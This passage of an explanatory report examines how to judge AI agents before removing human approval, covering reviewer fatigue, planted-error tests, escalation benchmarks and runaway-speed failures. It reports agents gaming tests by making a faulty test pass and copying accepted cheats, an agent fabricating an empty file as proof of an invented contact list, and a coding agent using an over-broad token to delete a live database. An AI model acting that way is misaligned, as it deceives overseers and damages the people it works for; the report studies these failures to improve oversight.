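Its evidence includes the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

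The staff figures are better evidence than turn length because they include a measure of success, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Turn length shows only that people let the agent continue. Anthropic also cites an outside estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but at a 50% success rate. Few organisations would let an agent work unsupervised if it failed half its tasks.

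The other explanation for the 93% is approval fatigue. A developer who has read 200 harmless prompts learns that reading them wastes time, and stops reading before the harmful one arrives. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does by itself, the less able its operator is to step in when it fails. Every prompt also delays the work the developer is trying to finish.

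Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

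The acceptance rate can't settle the matter. Let b be the share of proposed commands that are bad, c the share of bad commands that users refuse, and f the share of good commands that they refuse. Then

refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

By August 2026 users were accepting 97% of prompts and refusing 3%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If they refused 3% of good commands, b, the share of commands that were bad, could be zero. If they refused only bad commands, b would be 3% divided by c, the share of bad commands they caught. So b could be at most about 3% if users caught 95% of bad commands, but as high as 30% if they caught only 10%.

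Anthropic measured the missing number, c, under artificial conditions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts.

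The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Some of the decline may also have come from fast clickers, who reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Even so, real users would have to be several times more alert than the testers for their approval to mean much. If real users were no more alert, up to 22% of proposed commands could have been bad and they would still have accepted 97% of all commands. The real share of bad commands is surely much lower, but the acceptance rate doesn't show that.

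Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual commands. This fits the fatigue explanation, since plans are fewer and easier to understand than commands. But people also reject plans as a matter of taste, and many commands are routine.

Both explanations could be true, since a good agent gives its reviewers little reason to stay alert. Separating them takes two measurements. Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. A rested expert could measure the quality of the agent's commands by checking a random sample of those users accepted, with the whole task in view. If the expert finds hardly any bad commands, users were right to accept them even if they never read them. A company could also switch off approval prompts for randomly chosen users and compare how much work each group later has to undo, where no difference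 would mean the prompts weren't preventing much.

### Testing the reviewer

Hsu and colleagues would classify a bank's agent by how people review it in practice. If the logs show reflexive approval, they would treat the agent as one that already works by itself and asks for help when unsure, even if the software requires a click before every action.

Approval time is the easiest indicator to collect. A reviewer who accepts a 200-line change in two seconds hasn't read it, but two seconds is enough to check a command that lists the files in a folder. A two-minute approval may only mean that the reviewer was away from the screen. A firm should therefore compare approval times with the length and risk of what people approved. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, approval times for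 those requests should be longer.

Edit and rejection rates are harder to interpret, since low rates can also come from reviewers who have stopped checking. Rejections don't always mean errors either. One developer interviewed preferred to carry out justified deletions himself, so he would reject a correct proposal to delete something. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach, which would make rejections more informative.

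A team can directly measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 20 harmless mistakes into an agent's proposals over a month and uses software to intercept any that reviewers approve. The reviewers catch 12, or 60%. Over the same month, they stop 30 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the agent proposed about 30 / 0.6 = 50 of them, and about 20 went through.

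Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing only for chance in the planted test, the catch rate could be from 39% to 78%, so between 8 and 48 real errors may have gone through. With 200 planted errors and the same 60% catch rate, the range would narrow to between 15 and 27 real errors.

A larger test won't help if the planted errors are easier or harder to spot than the real ones. Suppose ten of the 20 were obvious, such as a wrong folder name, and reviewers caught nine. The other ten were subtle, such as a date filter that leaves out the last day of the month, and reviewers caught three. The number of real errors missed then depends on which kind the 30 were:

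| Real errors stopped | Estimated number proposed | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 obvious, 3 subtle | 30 + 10 = 40 | 10 |
| 9 obvious, 21 subtle | 10 + 70 = 80 | 50 |

The team should therefore model the planted errors on mistakes the agent has made and calculate a catch rate for each kind. It should also check whether the 30 rejections were correct. If six of them blocked good actions, reviewers stopped only 24 real errors, and the estimate falls to 40 errors proposed and 16 missed.

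Some errors are invisible in the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do (some reports involved both). The paper gives the example of a short, routine-looking command that runs a script. Any damage would come from code inside the script, so even a careful reader would approve the command. If every error planted in a test is visible on the screen, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch.

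A team should plant errors at random times throughout the day, because it will miss the effect of fatigue if it plants them only in the morning. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate may then hold only while the testing continues. Hsu and colleagues want protections to keep employers from using the results to punish staff. They leave open whether people who catch planted errors also respond well to unusual real cases.

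When reviewers catch few problems and let almost everything through, their approval is worthless as a judgement, but the outcomes of approved actions come close to what the agent would achieve unsupervised. With only 3% of commands refused, few outcomes remain unseen. A firm can therefore learn a lot about its agent by checking what happened after each approval, provided the approved actions were carried out.

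### When the software ignores the click

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, used the resulting orders, payments and other records, rather than the agent's own account, to check whether approved actions happened and rejected ones didn't. Three models each faced 100 retail cases twice, once with a request approved and once with it rejected. None of the 300 rejected actions took place, but the models left seven of the 300 approved requests unfinished. One model cancelled an order, then asked again about a second cancellation that the user had already approved. Not all seven were clear mistakes, since one model stopped to point out a price difference and ask for confirmation.

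The software around the model caused bigger losses. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a run had paused for approval and resumed. It stored the approval but never put the approved step back in the queue. When one reply approved two cancellations, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them, in all three tasks tested and with all three models. Both went through when the approvals arrived separately.

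Among 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, four carried out an action after the user clicked "Reject". Three never checked the user's answer, so one sent a customer reply, another queued a video and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route but then recorded the item as approved.

These figures don't show how common such faults are in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues deliberately chose risky cases and the CrewAI runs repeated 42 tasks many times. But a firm that counts clicks could record an unpaid refund as a success and a published post as a prevented error. It should check the payment or the post itself. It should also keep faults in the approval software separate from the agent's errors, because a lost refund doesn't show whether the agent was right to propose it.

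### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would merge

Someone may have to repair an agent's code even if every approved command runs as intended. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main version. Automated tests catch some faults before that decision, but code can pass them and still need work.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this gap using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written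 each change.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human-written changes, so a single rejection is weak evidence that code is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the rejection rate for AI changes that passed the tests was roughly half. Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a maintainer might fix in minutes. Others broke other code or didn't solve the original problem.

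The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a maintainer's comments. The result therefore shows that many of the models' changes needed more work after passing the tests, but not that agents can't write mergeable code. A firm that counts passing tests as finished jobs leaves out that extra work, just as a customer-service firm does when it ignores repairs made by its staff.

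The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figure of one half may be too pessimistic for current models. METR's *Notes* listed no newer comparison in late November 2026. Comparing the results with an earlier METR study can't show whether the gap is shrinking, because that study covered only 18 tasks and one model, used METR's own staff as reviewers, and had much larger tasks, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines instead of about 17. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the easier tasks of FrontierCode, another benchmark that tests whether code meets a maintainer's standard. That suggests the problem persisted in mid-2026, but FrontierCode's tasks and scoring are different.

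A merge isn't proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software and found no link between including a test and getting merged. For most merged fixes that included tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them didn't show that the fix had worked. Only one fix in nine included a test of the performance problem itself.

Some faults appear only when someone builds on the code. In an example from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), an agent had to make the CronTab module work with Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, as did the human developer's. But when a later task built on the agent's version, eight of ten tests failed, because the agent had fixed only the symptoms that the first tests checked. The agent completed the same task when it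 started from the developer's version. A firm that stopped tracking the change after it passed its first tests would have recorded it as a success and attributed the later failure to a different task.

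## Clinical audit agents: knowing when to hand a case to a person

Once an agent can act without approval, people see only the cases it escalates, so its decision about when to escalate becomes the main safeguard. Its record under human approval provides little evidence of how well it makes that decision, because reviewers see the doubtful cases whether or not the agent asks about them. Counting how often an agent asks questions, as Anthropic did for Claude Code, doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments.

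### When rejections replace questions

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested agents that plan work such as delivery routes and nurses' shifts. The person who requests the plan knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For example, the records may list 11:40 as the deadline for a van to return to its depot, when today's deadline is 10:00. The agent can ask about such facts before submitting a plan, and can revise the plan up to twice if the person rejects it.

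Nineteen people played this role in 79 sessions with one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agent's first plans were impossible to carry out 32.9% of the time, but after people rejected plans and the agent revised them, only 7.6% of the final plans were. When the agent had every fact from the start, 6.3% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. A firm that logged only the final plans would think the agent was nearly as good as one that started with every fact. Once the agent acts without approval, nobody rejects its first plan, so the relevant figure is 32.9%.

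The full benchmark has 43 tasks and a simulated person whose replies the researchers modelled on those sessions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, and 98% of its first plans were unworkable. Rejections brought that down to 58%. Three other models averaged four to eight questions per task. Between 58% and 81% of their first plans were unworkable, but after rejections the range was 42% to 44%, so their final results showed little of the difference in how well they had asked questions.

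### Sixteen systems and 750 audits

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much human review different agents need. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of past patient records. In one kind of audit, the agent must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the time of the scan and the blood results before and after it, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the clinical definition.

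The agent then gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence in the verdict as a percentage. The system accepts verdicts with confidence at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. An indeterminate verdict doesn't by itself send a case to a clinician, and it was the right answer in 20% of the audits.

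The researchers split the audits at random into two sets of 375. On the first set, they tried each threshold that a system's stated confidences allowed and calculated

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the agent keeps, a is the share of those it gets right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the clinician gets right. No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that h was 90%. Their target was 76%, but they required 81% on the first set, because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases usually does worse on the next. Of the thresholds that reached 81%, they chose the one that sent the fewest cases to review.

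They then froze that threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases. To pass, a system needed a lower 95% confidence limit of at least 76%. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases to review and reached an estimated 76.2%, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. Adjusting the threshold and retesting on the same cases would invalidate the test. Across the full range of targets, 95% of the frozen thresholds passed, compared with only 46% without the five-point margin.

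The main comparison, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites, is between two systems that were almost equally accurate alone:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help, first set | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Sent to review, second set | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Kept by the agent, second set | 228 | 264 |
| Wrong among those kept | 50 | 43 |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
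| Lower confidence limit | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The counts of kept and wrong cases were calculated from the published percentages. Sonnet 5 kept more cases and got fewer of them wrong, while GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work. An approval stage would have hidden this difference, because a clinician would have read every audit from both systems and corrected about the same number for each.

### The same errors with different confidence

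Suppose two agents each get 20 of 100 cases wrong, and a firm has a reviewer who gets 90% of cases right check the 30 cases in which each agent states the lowest confidence. Agent A tends to state low confidence when it is wrong, while Agent B's stated confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all 100 cases | 20 | 20 |
| Errors among the 30 sent to review | 16 | 6 |
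| Errors among the 70 kept | 4 | 14 |
| Reviewer's own errors | 3 | 3 |
| Errors that remain | 7 | 17 |

The share of cases an agent keeps is its coverage. If its confidence is informative, lowering coverage reduces the error rate among the cases it keeps. Agent B's error rate stays at 20% whatever the threshold, so the firm would have to review all 100 cases to get down to ten errors. The difference between the real systems was smaller. When each kept only the half of cases it was most confident about, Sonnet 5's error rate fell from 27.5% to 16.3%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 27.2% to 20.8%.

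An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make an agent easy to supervise. If an agent is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence on every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. An agent that states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong is badly calibrated, but sending every case below 99% to a person would catch all its mistakes.

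Calibration matters if a firm calculates its threshold from costs instead of finding it by testing. Suppose a review costs £5, an error costs £50 and the reviewer is always right. Review is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%, which for a calibrated agent means any confidence below 90%. That rule would have worked badly here. Across the 16 systems, "yes" and "no" verdicts both had an average confidence of 89%, but 86% of the "yes" verdicts were right and only 66% of the "no" verdicts were.

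Chatrath and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.12) between how accurate a system was and how well it ranked its own answers, so a firm can't assume that a more accurate model will be better at choosing which cases to escalate.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The 90% figure for the reviewer is the weakest assumption. It applies equally to every case, although the cases an agent is unsure about are probably harder for clinicians too. A clinician who sees the agent's verdict may also simply agree with it. The comparison changes a lot with the assumed reviewer:

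| Reviewer's assumed accuracy | GPT-5.4: sent to review | Sonnet 5: sent to review |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

A perfect reviewer nearly removes the gap. If the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, review alone can't reach the 81% required on the first set, so the agent has to score above 81% on the cases it keeps. GPT-5.4 managed this only by sending more than two thirds of its cases to review, and nine of the 16 systems had to send every case. A firm should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases before it chooses a threshold.

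The target is also low, only three or four points above what the two systems achieved alone. About 16% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 kept were wrong, and no clinician would have seen them. That might be acceptable for a rough count of past complications, but not for deciding a patient's treatment. For a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to review. This is mostly because the five-point margin raised the requirement on the first set to 90%, which is what the reviewer was assumed to achieve.

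An agent can also reach a correct verdict through a bad audit. In 21.9% of all runs, the agent's work had a procedural defect serious enough to disqualify it. Counting those runs as failures narrows the gap, with GPT-5.4 sending 46.9% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 sending 41.6%. The paper's text describes both models as undeployable on this stricter measure, but its table shows both passing.

Review rates at a single target are also noisy, because some systems output only a few different confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement. But the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 doesn't depend on the 76% target. With thresholds picked in hindsight on the second set, Sonnet 5 reached 85% reliability with 29.6% of cases reviewed, while GPT-5.4 needed 59.2%.

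Both sets of audits came from the same pool, so a pass is weak evidence of how the agent would perform at a hospital with different patients or a different record system. An agent may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of case, and a confidence threshold would then miss the error.

Auditing old records is also unusually forgiving because the agent changes nothing in the world. It can finish its work before anyone decides whether to trust it, whereas an agent that cancels bookings has to stop before the irreversible step.

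### Do agents ask in time?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when not to act, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero.

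The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the work, agents had already received it in 74% of the cases where they failed to stop.

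*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, tests agents on 300 coding and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts removed or obscured. The agent could get each fact by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. With all the facts supplied, models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

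The benchmark penalises both silence and pestering. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. The score combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an F1 score of 14.5%.

Many gaps become visible only after work starts. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. A firm that screens requests before the agent starts would therefore miss many of the cases that need a person.

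Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' December 2026 *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, and the leader, Muse Wonder, scored 79.7. Scale Labs doesn't label the scores, and they don't match the figures published in April, so they are useful only for comparing models within the ranking. Training can improve the skill directly. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for well-aimed questions on database tasks, it also asked better questions on coding tasks.

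A good score on one kind of work may not carry over to another. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 62.3 in the same ranking, but 58% of its first plans in the planning benchmark were unworkable, although it planned almost perfectly when it had every fact. It asked about eight questions per task, often about the wrong things. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that made no difference. Tang and colleagues' test was strict in that "any other constraints?" got no useful answer, whereas a real dispatcher would probably have mentioned the van.

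### Practising escalation before promotion

A firm can test escalation during the approval stage if it keeps the reviewer out of the agent's workflow. The agent's instructions should describe the job as it will be after promotion, with a way to call for help but no mention of someone checking each action. The software holds each action just before it takes effect so that a reviewer can check it. Before any human reply reaches the agent, the firm records whether the agent acted, asked for help or stopped. In a task with several steps, only the work up to the first rejection counts as unaided.

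The firm should also score missed and needless handovers separately. In an invented example, experts decide that 100 of 1,000 cases needed a person:

| | Needed a person | Didn't need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Agent handed over | 60 | 90 |
| Agent kept | 40 | 810 |

The agent failed to hand over 40% of the cases that needed a person and needlessly handed over 10% of the rest. It made the right choice 87% of the time overall, but accuracy alone is misleading here because an agent that never handed over a case would score 90%.

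The people who receive needless handovers can spot them, as Utah's doctors did with Doctronic's, but the firm has to read cases the agent kept to find the missed ones. Cases that need a person may be rare, so the firm can also create some with the paired design of *AgentAbstain*. It could remove the account number from a routine refund request, or make the invoice contradict the order. Even if the agent hands over all 60 such cases, its true rate of missed handovers could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

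A correct escalation also has to reach someone in time. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the request and then to gain competent control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. They give no measured times, so each firm needs to measure its own. Approval records can't supply these times, because a reviewer who has followed a case from the start can take over almost at once, while the person called after the agent's promotion may be in a meeting and know nothing about the case.

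Unannounced drills, including some at night, would show how long a handoff really takes. Suppose someone acknowledges a request after four minutes and needs another 11 to understand it. If the agent has queued a payment that goes out in ten minutes, it was right to escalate, but the payment will go out before the person understands the request unless the software also froze it. Drills would also expose agents that stop without telling anyone, which does no immediate damage but leaves nobody handling the case. Liu and colleagues' agents did this in 17.8% of the runs in which they should have stopped.

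Takeover times also depend on how often the agent escalates. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 audits a day and each review takes ten minutes. At the review rates in the main comparison, Sonnet 5 would need about 49 hours of clinicians' time a day and GPT-5.4 about 65. If the hospital had staffed for 49 hours but used GPT-5.4, the backlog would grow by 96 audits a day, reaching 480 after five days.

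## Trading software and agent networks: errors at machine speed

An agent that needs approval before each action can't get ahead of its reviewer, which limits how many errors can pile up before someone responds. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 of an agent's actions an hour, and 1% of them are wrong. The agent then proposes 0.6 errors an hour. Once it runs unsupervised at 6,000 actions an hour, it makes 60 errors an hour at the same 1% error rate. If nobody notices for half an hour, it will already have taken 30 wrong actions.

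### When all the errors have one cause

Thirty wrong refunds scattered among 3,000 are a nuisance. The damage is much worse if the errors share a cause and come together. Suppose instead that the agent is normally perfect, but about once every 50 hours something unusual, such as a new price list, makes it get every action wrong until someone stops it. The number of errors is then

actions per hour × hours until the agent stops

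If stopping the agent takes half an hour, it makes 3,000 errors in a row. Over 50 hours it takes 300,000 actions, so its average error rate is still 1%.

Under approval, the reviewer would probably stop the agent after two bad proposals, which take two minutes. Fifty hours of approval would then show two errors in 3,000 proposals, or 0.07%. After promotion, the same fault causes 15 times that error rate, only because it runs for longer.

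The approval stage might also miss the fault. If such faults occur at random, on average once every 50 hours, the chance of seeing none in 50 hours is e⁻¹, or 37%. The firm would then have 3,000 clean approvals. The rule of three would put the error rate below 0.1%, but it assumes that errors are independent. For this kind of fault, the firm has only 50 hours of evidence, no matter how many actions it reviewed in that time.

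Errors with a shared cause are at least easier to spot. Suppose that after the agent is promoted, a person still checks 60 randomly chosen actions an hour. She would find a scattered error only about once every 100 minutes, but during a shared fault every action she checked would be wrong. If she stopped the agent after two minutes, it would have taken about 200 bad actions instead of 3,000.

A firm could have a second AI model check every action instead, but the two models may make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

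### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented example of a fault running at full speed comes from Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares by mistake for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives these details. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

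The software split customers' orders into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight was adding code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

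When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back.

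Knight had some warning. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Senior staff saw a large position building soon after the opening. But their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed that limit in less than a second.

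One of the first attempted repairs removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. That left Power Peg on all eight, so more customer orders triggered it.

The analogy with AI agents is limited because this was ordinary software with an installation error. No person had ever approved its orders one at a time, so the case can't show that an approval record misled anyone. It does show how little time people have to respond to a fast system. It also suggests that judging single actions would be a poor test, because the error was in the number of orders, and many of them would have looked normal by themselves. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it.

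### A database deleted in one call

A single action can do great damage if the agent has access to enough systems. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the version of events from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to one project, but this one covered the whole account. The agent used it to send Railway a delete command.

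A person who deleted the same database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the command went through Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data at once. PocketOS's founder said the backups were gone too, while Railway says they only looked unavailable on its website. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the data was recovered on 27 April, which supports Railway's version. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

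Railway has an interest in how this story is told, and Abdelwahab goes on to recommend its other products for agents. But he admits the important fault, that the delay protected only the route people normally used. An agent could build a good record on the website and then do far more harm through the programming interface.

Approval might not have prevented this either, because the command identified its target only by a string of letters and digits, which doesn't show whether the database is live or a test copy.

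### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also pass errors to one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Vaid fixed each experiment's design and analysis in advance.

Each agent had to write a short program and could run it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the job. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer for that test's input.

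Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier programs, each labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the file contained only honest work, compared with 94% of those who saw a cheat that the check had accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In networks where honest agents gave no warnings, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after that, and 30% did three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

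Agents weren't randomly assigned cheating neighbours, so the last comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, where Vaid varied only the file's contents. The network result also didn't repeat on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A firm that approved these agents one at a time would have seen the 7%, because the 94% appears only when an agent can read other agents' accepted work. Human approval also hides the problem because a reviewer who rejects a cheat not only protects the customer but also keeps it out of the file that other agents read. If an automatic check replaces her and accepts the cheat, other agents can copy it.

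Telling agents about the automatic check may cause cheating. Of 68 agents working alone that were told code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, even with no example to copy. Of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not told this, 4 cheated. A firm that replaces a reviewer with automatic tests could easily add such a sentence to its agents' instructions.

Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but didn't end it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. It is still unknown whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop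 the copying.

These results come from one kind of task, designed so that honest work couldn't pass. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and most experiments, including those on networks, used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a firm should test its own agents in its own set-up.

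Reid and colleagues describe a similar case outside a controlled experiment. It happened in 2025 in the AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model asked to look it up created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

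### Testing at full speed

Before raising an agent's speed, a firm can replay real requests in a copy of its systems. SecureFlag, a security-training company, recommends re-running an agent's recent actions in an isolated environment and refusing it wider powers unless the results stay within safe limits. To test speed, the firm should have the agent act on the original requests again. An approval log with 60 requests an hour won't be enough, so the firm needs its full stream of requests, including those staff handled.

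Suppose a customer asks for the same refund by chat and by email, and the payment system takes ten seconds to record a payment. When a person must approve each action, the agent handles one request a minute, so the account already shows the first refund when the agent reaches the email. Without approval, at 6,000 actions an hour, the agent starts a new one every 0.6 seconds and may read the account before the first refund appears, then pay twice. Testing the agent on a copy of the payment system will reveal this error only if the copy has the same ten-second delay.

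The firm can also plant faults in the copy. Reid and colleagues suggest corrupted results, contradictory answers from tools, and helper agents that don't respond. To test for the copying Vaid found, the firm could put one bad but accepted piece of work in the shared files and count how many agents follow it over several rounds. All the agents have to be running, because agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

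After the replay, the firm can raise the live rate in steps. The right size of step depends on how many errors it can repair and how quickly it can stop the agent. Suppose staff can put right 200 wrong actions:

| Actions per hour | Errors if a shared fault runs for half an hour | Time to stop the agent before 200 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 600 | 300 | 20 minutes |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 2 minutes |

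The firm shouldn't move to 6,000 an hour until it has shown, in an unannounced drill, that it can stop the agent within two minutes. In practice this means stopping it automatically.

Each step must also last long enough to include the unusual conditions that could trigger a fault. Knight installed its new code in stages, starting on 27 July. But the stock exchange programme didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier days presumably included no orders that could switch on Power Peg.

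### Caps and automatic stops

A cap on actions per minute can stop a burst of errors within seconds. Suppose 10% of an agent's 6,000 actions an hour are refunds, or ten a minute on average. A fault then makes it refund every request, which is 100 a minute. The firm has to choose how many refunds in one minute should trigger a stop:

| Stop at | False stops | Wrong refunds before the stop |
|---|---|---|
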